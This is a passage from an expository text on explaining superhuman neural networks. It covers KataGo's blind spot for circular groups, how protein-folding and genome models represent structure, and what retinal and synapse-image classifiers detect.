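On each board they chose ten stones, left the others in place and ran KataGo's value network on all 1,024 combinations of the ten. A sum of about 100 to 250 interactions closely reproduced the outputs. That is fewer than 1,024 numbers, but still a lot to explain ten stones on one board. With enough interactions, such a sum can reproduce any function exactly, so the close fit doesn't show that KataGo computes its evaluation this way. The notable finding is that most interactions were small.

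Since 100 interactions are too many to teach, the researchers looked for combinations of stones that appeared in many of them and showed these to professional players. Some of the combinations made sense. In one game, adding a certain white stone to a combination lowered its value for White, and the professionals agreed that the stone was a wasted move.

Other patterns confused them. In another game, stones 1, 2 and 3 favoured White by 1.34 together with stone 4, but favoured Black by 1.71 together with stone 9. This could be knowledge that people lack, or an artefact of the method, because removing stones creates positions that would never arise in a game. Zhou and colleagues report no test of whether players improved by studying the patterns, as Schut and colleagues did with chess grandmasters.

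The method also seems badly suited to finding the ring problem. A ring is closed only if all its stones are present, and a large ring has more than ten. One version of the method penalises interactions among six or more stones, because the researchers regard such patterns as too specific to one board to be worth teaching.

### Procedures that usually agree with the rules

KataGo has had other weaknesses of this kind. Go programs sometimes overlook that a very large group is about to lose its last liberty, and they misplay some long, complicated openings. Wu dealt with these one at a time by giving the network extra inputs or training positions. Partway through its training, Wang and colleagues' adversary beat KataGo with its search turned off by capturing large groups, most of which weren't rings. Wang and colleagues also made a position by hand in which Black wins simply by connecting two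 black groups whenever White plays between them. When KataGo plays both sides from there, Black loses 40% of the time.

A program that applied the capture rule directly would have no special trouble with circular groups, because the rule doesn't depend on a group's shape. KataGo's network seems to have learned a collection of procedures that agree with the rules in the positions it usually encounters. The modular-addition network learned a procedure that works for nearly every pair of numbers, but it was trained on 30% of all possible pairs, whereas self-play covers only a tiny fraction of Go positions. In self-play, KataGo also faces copies of itself, which misjudge the same circular groups and so are unlikely to attack them.

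KataGo's high rating did not reveal this weakness. If dangerous circular groups occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, losing all of those games to an otherwise equal opponent would lower a program's rating by less than one Elo point. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them.

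## Networks that predict protein structure and read genomes

KataGo's network learned procedures that usually agree with the rules of Go. Researchers disagree about whether networks that predict protein shapes have learned procedures that similarly approximate the laws of physics.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Biologists call each amino acid in the chain a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. A structure-prediction network takes the sequence of residues and outputs coordinates for their atoms.

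No expert can predict a protein's structure from its sequence by eye. A protein chain has an astronomical number of possible shapes, and residues far apart in the sequence often end up touching. Measuring one structure in the laboratory takes months to years, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 2. By then researchers had measured the structures of about 100,000 proteins, out of billions with known sequences. In the 2020 round of CASP, a blind structure-prediction contest, AlphaFold 2 was about as accurate as laboratory measurements for most proteins and far more accurate than any other method.

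AlphaFold 3 also models how proteins interact with other biological molecules. The open programs OpenFold and Boltz-1 follow the designs of AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3, respectively. Folding programs normally output a single structure, even for proteins that change shape.

### From related sequences to coordinates

AlphaFold 2 first collects the sequences of related proteins, because they contain evolutionary evidence of which residues touch. Suppose a positively charged residue at position 12 attracts a negatively charged one at position 47. If a mutation makes position 12 negative, the two residues repel each other, and the protein may not work properly until position 47 becomes positive. The two positions therefore tend to change together across related sequences.

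The main part of the network, the trunk, has 48 blocks of layers. It keeps lists of numbers for the residues and one list for every pair of residues. Researchers call the lists for pairs the pair representation. A protein with 200 residues has 40,000 such pairs.

ESMFold, a related program from Meta, uses its lists for single residues to update its lists for pairs. For residues i and j, each block computes a vector u from i's list and a vector v from j's, then updates the pair's list using the entry-by-entry products and differences of u and v. If one entry stood for charge, +1 or −1, the product would be −1 for opposite charges and +1 for equal ones. Whether the charges differ is again an exclusive-or, and neither residue's list alone contains it.

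The block also makes the pairs consistent with one another. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so each pair receives information from the other two sides of every triangle it belongs to. After the last block, a structure module turns the lists into coordinates. The program then feeds its results back into the first block and goes through the trunk again, usually several times.

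DeepMind's team also trained a separate structure module for each block, leaving the trunk unchanged, to see what structure the network had reached by that point. For some proteins the final shape appeared within a few blocks, but for a difficult coronavirus protein the trunk rearranged large pieces for many blocks before the structure settled. Because each module was trained on its own block, this approach avoids one weakness of the method that reads moves from Leela's middle layers. But a trained module may also do some of the folding itself.

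### Judging structures without related sequences

In nature, a protein folds into a low-energy shape without any information about related proteins, so a network that had learned the physics should need only the protein's own sequence. AlphaFold 2 usually fails unless it is also given the sequences of related proteins. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that it has still learned something like an energy function, and needs the related sequences only to find which possible shapes to search among.

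To test this, they gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence, no related sequences, and a candidate structure that might be right or wrong. They scored each candidate by multiplying together AlphaFold's two confidence measures and the candidate's similarity to AlphaFold's output. They did this for thousands of candidates for each of 133 proteins, then compared the ranking by score with the candidates' true accuracy.

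| Method | Average rank correlation with true accuracy |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold, without related sequences | 0.925 |
| DeepAccNet, a network trained to judge structures | 0.831 |
| Rosetta, an energy function that people designed | 0.760 |

Memorised structures don't easily explain this result, because AlphaFold predicted the same proteins poorly without a candidate structure to start from. Those predictions had an average similarity to the true structure of 0.408 on a scale up to 1. AlphaFold also beat all the other judging methods entered in the 2020 CASP contest.

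AlphaFold, like AlphaZero, seems better at evaluating candidates than at finding them. When Roney and Ovchinnikov added a search that used one copy of AlphaFold to propose structures and another to evaluate them, predictions from a single sequence improved substantially for 50 of 123 proteins.

"Energy" here means a score that is best near the true structure, rather than a physical quantity. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* (2025) also concludes that AlphaFold has probably learned an energy function, but that this function probably doesn't resemble the natural one except near its low points. Such a score can be used to recognise a good structure, but it may reveal little about how a protein reaches that structure or what happens when conditions change.

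### Proteins with a piece missing

Cells sometimes make a version of a protein that lacks a section from the middle of a folded region. The remaining chain probably can't hold its old shape, but its sequence is still very similar to the full protein's. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) gave 18 such sequences to AlphaFold 2, ESMFold and OmegaFold.

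One was a version of myoglobin, a muscle protein, without two of its helices (spiral stretches of chain). All three programs predicted the shape of ordinary myoglobin minus those helices. AlphaFold's prediction differed from the corresponding part of the real protein by only 0.49 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. The predicted shape had a cleft lined with water-repelling residues, which normally press against the missing helices. Many of the other predictions had the same fault, often with high confidence.

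Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured the true shapes of these shortened proteins, so the error is very likely but not certain. If they are right, "it predicts the full protein with a piece cut out" briefly describes what the networks will do here, much like the description for KataGo's rings.

Proteins that switch between two shapes are another difficult test, because a good energy function should give both shapes good scores. In *AlphaFold2 has more to learn about protein energy landscapes* (2023), Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues produced over 280,000 predictions for 93 such proteins. AlphaFold 2 found both shapes for only about 25% of them, although both had probably been in its training data. Selecting predictions by its confidence scores also tended to discard correct alternatives. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*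 (2024) attributes even the successes to remembered structures rather than learned physics.

I think these findings are compatible with Roney and Ovchinnikov's. A network trained almost entirely on complete, stable proteins can learn which arrangements of residues are plausible in them and still be wrong about a fragment or a second shape.

### Contacts from pairs of motifs

ESMFold predicts a protein's structure without looking up related sequences. It starts from ESM-2, a protein language model trained to fill in hidden residues, which provides information about which residues are in contact. ESM-2 is more accurate for proteins with many relatives in its training data, which suggests that it stores evolutionary patterns in its weights.

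Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model stores whole proteins or smaller pieces. They hid an entire sequence except for two segments of 11 residues that touch in the folded protein. Then they revealed more of the sequence and checked whether the model again predicted the contact. If the model had to recognise the whole protein, revealing residues scattered along the chain should help about as much as revealing residues next to the segments.

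Revealing nearby residues helped much more. For segments 50 to 100 residues apart, revealing 22 residues on the outer side of each segment was enough to restore half of the contacts, and this worked about 2.5 times as well as revealing residues at random. The change was often abrupt. In one starch-binding protein, ESM-2 predicted none of the contact when 13 extra residues were revealed on each side, and all of it when 14 were.

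Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 stores pairs of motifs (short characteristic stretches of sequence) that tend to touch when they are a certain distance apart in the sequence. They don't rule out that the model has also learned whole folds, but it can predict a contact without using the whole fold.

A rough count shows why storing pieces makes sense. There are about 20,000 known protein families. With 256 positions per protein and 400 possible combinations of amino acids for each pair of positions, a complete table would need

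20,000 × 32,640 pairs × 400 ≈ 261 billion numbers

Keeping only pairs that touch, at about four contacts per position, reduces this to

20,000 × 512 pairs × 400 ≈ 4 billion numbers

ESM-2 stops improving much at around 3 billion weights. The match may be a coincidence, but it makes it plausible that the model stores a large memory of contacts. Motifs shared by several protein families would compress that memory further.

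Researchers have also traced a smaller skill inside such models. Many proteins contain repeated stretches, and a model can fill in a hidden residue in one repeat by copying from the other. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) found that two newer models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, rely heavily on "induction heads" to do this. These are attention heads that find an earlier match and copy what followed it. In ESM-C, these heads raise the correct residue's score in the middle layers, and later feed-forward layers increase the model's confidence in that residue.

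### Making a hairpin from a helix

The most direct evidence of how a trunk folds a protein comes from Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026). *Two Stages of Folding* studied ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1, concentrating on two simple shapes, the helix and the hairpin. In a hairpin, the chain runs straight, turns and comes back alongside itself.

Researchers copied ESMFold's activations from a protein with a hairpin into the matching region of one with helices, or the other way round. Copying both residue and pair information in all 48 blocks produced the donor's shape in about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts. The researchers then repeated the successful cases, copying activations in only one block.

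Patching residue information worked best at the very start, again in about 40% of cases, then soon stopped working. Patching pair information had little effect until about block 25 and worked best near block 35. All three programs showed this pattern. ESMFold writes information about the residues into the pair representation in the first ten or so blocks. When the researchers blocked that route, the early patches failed. Later blocks compute the geometry from the pair representation.

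The early blocks pass on information about charge, among other things. The researchers found a direction in activation space that separates positive from negative residues, then shifted the activations for two neighbouring helices in opposite directions along it. This produced hairpins in all three programs. Shifting the two sides of an existing hairpin towards the same charge moved them about 10 ångströms apart.

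Electrical attraction and repulsion would have this effect, but the result doesn't prove that the networks learned physics. In real hairpins, opposite charges face each other more often than like charges, so a network that had learned only this statistical pattern should respond in much the same way.

In late blocks, a simple probe on the pair representation accounted for about 90% of the variation in distances between residues. When the researchers shifted pairs towards the typical distance across a hairpin, hairpins formed. Scaling up the whole pair representation just before the structure module made the protein expand, and scaling it down made the protein shrink.

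The pair representations in ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1 are similar enough to exchange between programs. After a fitted linear conversion, patches from OpenFold produced hairpins in ESMFold in up to about 15% of cases and patches from Boltz-1 in about 10%, compared with 22% for ESMFold's own. The three programs seem to have learned much the same arrangement despite their different inputs and designs, whereas networks trained on modular addition sometimes learned different procedures for the same sums. Separate training runs of OpenFold also learned in a similar order, beginning with a one-dimensional version of the structure, according to the review *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* (2024).

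These results all concern regions of 12 to 25 residues. Lu and colleagues haven't tested whether larger sheets or contacts between distant parts of a protein form the same way. The altered proteins also had low confidence scores and sometimes broken chains, so some interventions pushed the network into states that no real sequence produces.

### Features in the folding trunk

In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried to cover more of the trunk by training sparse autoencoders on five of ESMFold's 48 blocks. They had a language model label 8,567 features. Geometric labels, such as "residue contact" or "strand pairing", made up 91% of those in the pair representation and 57% of those in the residue lists. Many of the remaining labels in the residue lists named an amino acid.

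They also measured how much the trunk's features add to what a probe can read from ESM-2's final layer. The scores below are the probability that a probe ranks a true case above a false one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Property | ESM-2 alone | With trunk features |
|---|---|---|
| Two residues touch | 0.636 | 0.954 |
| Two paired strands run in the same direction | 0.873 | 0.959 |
| Residue is in an active site | 0.978 | 0.984 |
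| Residue is buried inside the protein | 0.827 | 0.827 |

This fits a division of labour in which ESM-2 supplies information about single residues and the trunk computes relations between them. But Zhang and colleagues report that a small add-on trained to read contacts from ESM-2's attention patterns gets 87% of its strongest long-range predictions right, so the low score for contacts doesn't mean that ESM-2 lacks the information. The trunk may be recovering and refining contacts that ESM-2 has already stored in a form that Liu's probe can't read.

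Liu and colleagues then traced which features influence which later ones. They judged about 73% of these links to agree with known biochemistry, but some of the agreement is loose. For example, they count a link from "leucine" to a long-range contact as supported because leucine tends to lie inside proteins, where residues meet. Many pairs of labels have some such connection, so the 73% means little without the figure for random pairs. Their intervention on the features is better evidence, though the effect is modest. Removing the earlier feature changed the later one 1.42 times as much as a matched control did.

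### Neurons against sparse features in ESM-2

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) made the best-known comparison of neurons and sparse features in a protein model. They used the smallest ESM-2, which has 8 million weights and six layers, and trained sparse autoencoders with 10,240 features on each layer's 320 values per residue. They compared the neurons and the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts mark things such as binding sites and structural regions.

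A match needed an F1 score above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fall inside the marked regions. Recall is normally the share of marked residues that activate the feature, but this gives low scores to features that fire on only a few residues in each region. One feature fires on two residues in each of 45 enzyme regions that are hundreds of residues long. Its precision is perfect, but its ordinary recall is 0.011, so its F1 is 0.02. Simon and Zou instead counted a region as found if the feature fired anywhere in it, which raises the F1 to 1.

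| | Neurons | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Number per layer | 320 | 10,240 |
| Matching a concept, in the best layer | 46 | 2,548 |
| Share matching | 14% | 25% |
| Different concepts matched | 15 | 143 |

There are 32 times as many features as neurons, which makes the jump from 46 to 2,548 less impressive than the rise from 15 to 143 concepts. A control with shuffled weights produced hundreds of features for single amino acids but none for the biological concepts, so the features for biological concepts come from what the model learned.

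However, the "neurons" in this comparison are entries in the running total that passes from layer to layer, not the units with a nonlinear step that Cammarata and others now find readable in language models. The comparison therefore doesn't show that ESM-2's nonlinear units are unreadable, or that superposition is the reason.

Simon and Zou also steered features that respond to collagen, a protein in which every third residue is glycine. They raised the features' activation on one glycine and hid the residue three places further on. The model then gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position. Steering features that respond to glycine in general changed the prediction only at the steered position. This is good evidence that the collagen features represent the repeating pattern, though that pattern is among the simplest in protein biology.

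### Features in a genome model

Evo 2 applies the language-model approach to DNA. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes its training on 9 trillion DNA letters from all kinds of life, with up to a million letters in view at once. Its task is to predict the next letter. To judge a mutation, researchers compare the probabilities it gives the two versions of a sequence:

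score = log P(mutated sequence) − log P(original sequence)

A strongly negative score suggests that the mutation disrupts a biological function. Although the network wasn't trained on disease data, its scores help identify harmful mutations, including in the breast cancer gene BRCA1. No person could predict these effects from raw DNA alone.

The Evo 2 team used a sparse autoencoder to find features for the boundaries of gene segments, for places where regulatory proteins bind, and for helices in the proteins the DNA encodes. Features for gene segments also worked on the woolly mammoth's genome, which was not in the training data.

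One feature in Evo 2 fires on viral DNA inside bacterial genomes and on the snippets of viral DNA that bacteria store, between repeated sequences, as a defence against viruses. The feature still fired when the team replaced the snippets with scrambled DNA. The team takes this as a sign that the model has learned to associate such places with viruses instead of memorising viral sequences. "Viral DNA" is therefore an incomplete label, since the feature responds partly to the surroundings.

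Combinations of features may matter as much as single ones. In 2026 Goodfire used Evo 2's activations to build a classifier for disease-causing mutations. Averaging activations along the sequence would discard information about which features occur together, so the classifier also records these combinations, such as a motif inside a particular structure.

### From features to the laboratory

DNA designed with Evo 2 has worked in the laboratory. According to *Evo 2*, a progress report by Arc Institute, which led the project, 16 of 285 viruses designed with the model multiplied and attacked the intended bacteria. Researchers also designed DNA whose pattern of open and closed regions spelled "ARC" and "EVO2" in Morse code, and measurements in mouse cells closely matched the design. But the team made these designs by generating sequences, with extra training for the viruses and separate predictive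 models for the Morse code, rather than by understanding the model's features. Goodfire described using those features to steer generation as still at an early stage.

So far, features have more often led to plausible candidates. Simon and Zou found a protein that strongly activated a feature for a known motif but wasn't labeled with that motif in Swiss-Prot, and they used another database to confirm that the motif was there. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026) used features to pick out residues that may help small antibodies withstand heat. The paper calls these residues candidates, and experts still had to interpret the features by hand.

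Laboratory data support some features more directly. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) counted the positions at which a mutation silences a feature, such as one for a binding site. Mutations that silenced a feature at more positions also tended to reduce the protein's function more in laboratory tests, although the features were trained without data from those tests. This supports the features' labels, but it only confirms known biology.

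Lu and colleagues point to two discoveries in neighbouring fields. One is a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers that Goodfire reported in January 2026. The other is a structural class of antibiotics from 2024, which researchers found by identifying which parts of a molecule drove a network's prediction. The antibiotic method explains predictions by their inputs and doesn't require understanding the network's units or features.

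### A short procedure and a long memory

How briefly a network's ability to predict protein folding can be explained depends partly on how much of that ability is memory. It is easy to explain how to use a telephone directory, but that explanation does not include the numbers. If ESM-2 stores billions of facts about which motifs touch, a complete account of its predictions has to include them, and nothing about evolution suggests that they follow from a few rules. The explanation would then be long because of its subject, which would not show that the network works only as an inseparable whole.

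The procedure that uses the memory could still be short. Lu and colleagues have outlined one that goes from residue chemistry to pairs to distances to coordinates, and their interventions show that the network follows parts of it. The sparse features mostly describe what the network represents along the way. Nobody has yet combined the outline and the features into instructions for working out the structure of a new sequence. Liu's features can be used to predict ESMFold's accuracy at each residue, and in the last block they account for 60% of the variation, but the researchers have to run ESMFold to get them.

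## Networks that see what experts cannot in medical and microscope images

Eye specialists look at photographs of the retina every day, whereas people learn little from looking at a protein sequence. In 2018 a network detected something in retinal photographs that the specialists had missed. They can look at the same photographs again, so this is a good test of whether people can learn what a network detects without finding out how it computes its answers.

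### Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, used data from 284,335 patients to train networks to predict risk factors for heart disease from photographs of the back of the eye. The photographs show the blood vessels, the optic disc (the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the fovea (a small pit that provides the sharpest vision). The networks also predicted the patient's sex almost perfectly.

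The usual score for this kind of task is the AUC:

AUC = probability that a random man's photograph gets a higher "male" score than a random woman's

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gets 1. Poplin and colleagues reported 0.97.

Two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had replicated this. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, then came close. They were clinicians who wrote no code and used an automated training service from Google. With 173,819 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, they got an AUC of 0.93 and classified 86.5% of single photographs correctly. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) also reports an AUC of 0.93,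 from either eye. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, got a lower AUC of 0.80 with mixed hospital patients.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing a man's eye and a woman's, and asked them to pick the man's. The ophthalmologists got 51.6% right, and 31 people with no experience of such photographs got 52.0%. Neither group did reliably better than guessing. These scores can be compared with the network's AUC of 97%, which is the share of such pairs it would rank correctly, although the photographs were different.

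### Heat maps show where, not what

The first attempt at an explanation used heat maps, which colour each part of an image by how much it contributed to the answer. In Google's announcement of the result, *Assessing Cardiovascular Risk Factors with Computer Vision*, Peng (2018) wrote that the team had "opened the 'black box'" this way. Ophthalmologists recorded what a sample of the maps highlighted. For predictions of sex, the maps highlighted the optic disc in 78% of cases and the blood vessels in 71%.

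That explains little, because a highlighted disc could mean that the network uses the disc's size, its brightness, the sharpness of its edge or the colour of the tissue around it. The map is also coarse, a grid of 73 by 73 cells that each cover about 8 by 8 pixels of the photograph. It came from a separate, much smaller network than the one that made the predictions. Ilanchezian (2021) called the evidence from heat maps tentative.

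### Cues that people can measure

A team in Japan led by Yamashita measured about 40 properties of the photographs directly, without using a network, such as the angles between vessels and the colour beside the optic disc. A formula built from the most useful ones identified sex with 77.9% accuracy. However, the sample was 76 men and 36 women, so always answering "man" would have been right 68% of the time. Delavari and colleagues also object that the team did not correct for testing so many properties at once. With 40 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about two would look significant by chance. The angles have some independent support, since the University of Bonn's *Fundus2Sex* project found them by covering parts of the image and watching the network's answer change.

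Delavari and colleagues drew hypotheses from a network and then tested them on new photographs. Much as Olah and colleagues had done with curve detectors, they adjusted photographs to make their network more confident that each one came from a man, or from a woman. The "male" versions gained thick vessel-like tubes and a more prominent optic disc. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, also mentions a dark ring around the disc.

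These pictures are poor evidence on their own. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2023) describes an older method that painted unnatural blood vessels over signs of disease so that a network would classify the eye as healthy. Extra vessels might therefore be an artefact of altering retinal images.

The Vancouver team turned what they saw into 14 measurable hypotheses. Nine held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again in another 400. Although the heat maps had highlighted the optic disc, the differences that held up in both rounds were in the tissue around it, not in the disc's size, brightness or sharpness.

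The last column below gives the share of man–woman pairs that someone would get right with perfect measurements of each cue alone. It is calculated from the reported effect sizes, assuming bell-shaped distributions.

| Cue | Men | Women | Pairs right from this cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions in the vessel network | 349 | 333 | 58% |
| Branches in the vessel network | 351 | 335 | 58% |
| Brightness around the optic disc (0 to 1) | 0.669 | 0.682 | 57% |
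| Total length of vessels (pixels) | 11,381 | 11,148 | 56% |
| Vessel cover in the upper outer quarter | 14.2% | 13.9% | 55% |

All five cues together would give about 65% if they were independent. But the number of junctions, the number of branches and the total length measure nearly the same thing, so the real figure is probably a little lower.

### Teaching the cues

The same ophthalmologists and non-experts then had about 15 minutes of training. They saw a short presentation on the cues and practised on 50 pairs, with feedback after each. When they took the 100-pair test again, both groups had improved by about 14 percentage points.

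| Who or what picks the man's eye | Pairs right |
|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists, before training | 51.6% |
| Ophthalmologists, after training | 65.9% |
| Non-experts, after training | 66.2% |
| Network of Delavari and colleagues | 72.8% |
| Network of Korot and colleagues | 93% |
| Network of Poplin and colleagues | 97% |

People who were taught therefore achieve about 70% of the Delavari network's advantage over guessing, but only about a third of the Poplin network's. Delavari and colleagues say the first comparison is consistent with people having learned everything the team had extracted from the network. But their network was weak, trained on roughly 1/540 as many images as Poplin's. They had trained a somewhat better network for the earlier version of the paper, but explained the simpler one because its pictures were easier to read.

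As with the chess grandmasters, there was no comparison group. Nobody practised on 50 pairs without hearing about the cues, so the practice itself might explain much of the result. People did about as well as perfect measurements of all five cues would allow, yet it's hard to believe that anyone can see by eye that a retina has 349 junctions instead of 333. They may have learned something from the practice pairs that isn't among the five cues.

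Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to a study of sexing day-old chicks, which was thought to require long experience. Novices did as well as professionals once they were told which feature to look for. On this view, the hard part is finding the cue, and the rest of the network's advantage comes from cues that people could also use if someone identified them.

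Korot and colleagues are less hopeful. They think specialists may never get an answer, because the network combines patterns from billions of tiny pixel differences in a way no person can match. The weakness of the known cues gives this some support, since reaching an AUC of 0.97 would take over a hundred independent cues of that strength. A handful of stronger cues would also be enough, but specialists would have been more likely to notice those. A list of a hundred faint differences would still be an explanation by parts, but nobody could learn it in 15 minutes.

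### Which chemical a synapse uses

A synapse is a junction where one nerve cell passes a chemical signal, called a neurotransmitter, to another. The chemical largely determines whether the signal excites or inhibits the receiving cell. Electron microscopes show the structure of a synapse in great detail but not which chemical it releases. Experts can partly infer the chemical from structure alone in larger animals, but they can't do so reliably in flies. Laboratory tests can take weeks per cell type and had identified the neurotransmitter for only about 700 of the roughly 7,000 types in the fly's central brain.

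Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained a network on synapses from those known types. The network takes a cube of image data 640 nanometres wide and predicts one of six neurotransmitters. On 40,104 synapses from 185 neurons outside the training data, it was right 87% of the time on average, compared with 17% for guessing. Each fly neuron is thought to use mostly one of these chemicals, so the researchers also took the most common prediction across all of a neuron's synapses, which raised accuracy to 94%. In a second fly's brain, accuracy was 78% for single synapses and 91% for whole neurons.

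The 94% accuracy for whole neurons is lower than the 87% accuracy for single synapses would suggest. The vote included only neurons with more than 30 synapses. If the network classified each synapse correctly 87% of the time and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 31 synapses would be wrong for fewer than one neuron in a million. It was wrong for about one in 17, so the errors must be concentrated in particular neurons that the network consistently misclassifies.

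### Altering an image until the answer flips

Ordinary heat maps failed here because the highlighted areas were too large and varied too much. Eckstein and colleagues instead used counterfactual images, which show what the same synapse would look like if it used another chemical.

They trained a separate network to translate images of, say, GABA synapses into images of acetylcholine synapses. It learns to change whatever distinguishes the two groups and to leave alone what doesn't, such as the angle of the synapse. They kept a pair only if the classifier labelled the real image GABA and the altered one acetylcholine. Then they looked for the smallest region of the real image that, pasted into the altered one, would turn the answer back to GABA:

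hybrid = m·real + (1 − m)·altered

where m is 1 inside the region and 0 everywhere else. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) compared this approach with single-image heat maps on four datasets, and it did better on all of them.

People could see the differences when they compared matched pairs. The researchers accepted a difference only if it appeared in both directions. For example, if going from GABA to acetylcholine brightened something, going back had to darken it. Some differences were smaller than a pixel, such as changes in the width of vesicles (the bubbles that hold the neurotransmitter), and nobody would spot these by comparing two unrelated synapses.

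They then measured 222 real synapses without knowing the predicted chemical. Acetylcholine synapses did have a brighter gap between the two cells than GABA or glutamate synapses. Glutamate synapses had larger vesicles than GABA synapses, and their T-bars (T-shaped structures where fly synapses release their chemical) were darker than those of acetylcholine synapses. The vesicle result is probably less certain than its p-value suggests, because the test treated vesicles from the same synapse as independent.

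This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the retina, because swapping the region changes the network's answer and the differences also appear in real images. But nobody taught people these cues and tested them, or measured how often a simple rule based on gap brightness, vesicle size and T-bar darkness identifies the right chemical. It is therefore unknown how much of the network's 87% accuracy these cues can recover.

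Counterfactual images of the retina have also improved. Ilanchezian and colleagues add some noise to a photograph, then remove it while steering the image towards a different diagnosis and keeping it close to the original. Experts could not tell the results from real photographs. But their work is on eye disease, and realism isn't enough. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) warns that editing retinal scans may also change the details that identify the person, so that the image no longer shows the same eye with only one change.

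### Shortcuts that look like expertise

A network may also do well by using a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the right answer in its training data but isn't reliably connected to it. Image classifiers got part of their ImageNet accuracy from quirks of that dataset. Shortcuts are more dangerous when no expert can do the task, because nobody can recognize a wrong answer by looking at it.

The fly network makes a documented error that may come from a shortcut. It labelled Kenyon cells, which help flies form memories, as dopamine cells, but they release acetylcholine. Eckstein and colleagues suspect that synapses from other neurons in this crowded part of the brain contributed to such errors. The 640-nanometre cube contains some of each synapse's surroundings, so the network may have used neighbouring synapses to choose the label. The researchers did not test this by blanking out the neighbours,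 so the cause is unconfirmed.

The researchers did test for other shortcuts. A network could recognise the brain region instead of the synapse and guess a chemical that is common there. But accuracy stayed high when they trained on some regions and tested on others, and when they did the same with groups of neurons with different developmental origins. Predictions for 95% of matched cell types also agreed between the two brains, but this is weaker reassurance because the Kenyon cell error appeared in both. Researchers caught that error only because they already knew the answer from other experiments, which they don't for most cell types.

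Delavari and colleagues excluded retinal images of diseased eyes so that their network couldn't use diseases that are more common in one sex as a clue. Korot and colleagues tested theirs on 252 photographs from a London eye hospital, taken with a different camera model. It got 85.4% right when the fovea was healthy, almost the same as on UK Biobank, so it probably wasn't relying on a quirk of that study. It got only 69.4% right when the fovea was diseased.

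Korot and colleagues' strangest result is that the network was still right for 77% of 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade. Many fine vessel branches would presumably be hard to make out in those photographs. They suspect the network uses faint differences in brightness that people can't see. Those differences could reflect real biology or how the photographs were taken.

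*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) proposes that a panel of medical, technical and social experts review each attribute that the generated images bring out. Such a panel can recognise a suspicious cue only once it is visible.

### What happens between the image and the answer

All of this work explains the networks by properties of the images. The researchers changed the input and watched the output, or used the network's internal calculations only to find which pixels mattered. They did not report what any single unit responds to or remove units to see what the network lost. The explanation "men have more branching vessels" fits equally well whether one unit counts branches or thousands of units each carry a little information about branching.

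It also isn't certain that the retinal network uses the five cues. Delavari and colleagues confirmed that the cues differ between men and women, which could be true even if the network didn't use some of them. They could test one cue by darkening only the tissue around the disc in real photographs and measuring how much the network's output changes.

Looking inside the Vancouver team's network would not be especially difficult. It is a VGG-16, the same design in which Bau and colleagues found and removed units that detect airplanes and snow. Their method needs images with the relevant areas marked, and the Vancouver team had already marked the vessels and optic discs in 500 photographs to take its measurements.

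## Arguments that a network must be studied as a whole

Some researchers would expect little from a search for meaningful units in the Vancouver team's retinal network. They think that studying single units, or even parts in general, is the wrong way to explain anything complicated. This view began with recordings from the brain and is older than any of the superhuman networks.

### Scraps of signal

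David Robinson, who studied how the brain moves the eyes, argued in *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function* (1992) that explaining a real neural network cell by cell is futile. He thought that hidden units hold only "bits and scraps of signals". Engineers who train a network to control a machine don't examine its hidden units, because they would learn almost nothing from them. Robinson complained that neurophysiologists nevertheless spend their careers examining individual brain cells.

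Robinson, in *Information Processing to Create Eye Movements*, works through an example. One system in the brain turns the eyes to compensate for head movements, another follows moving targets, and a third makes the eyes jump from one target to the next. Each sends a command for eye velocity (V, P and S respectively) to the same region of the brainstem. A cell there fires at the rate

R = R0 + p·P + v·V + s·S

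where R0 is a high background rate. The numbers p, v and s vary from cell to cell, apparently at random. When Robinson and a colleague trained an artificial network on the same job, its hidden units developed the same kind of mixtures.

Two invented cells, with the background rate left out, show how this can work:

cell 1 = 0.2·P + 0.7·V + 0.5·S

cell 2 = 0.8·P + 0.3·V + 0.5·S

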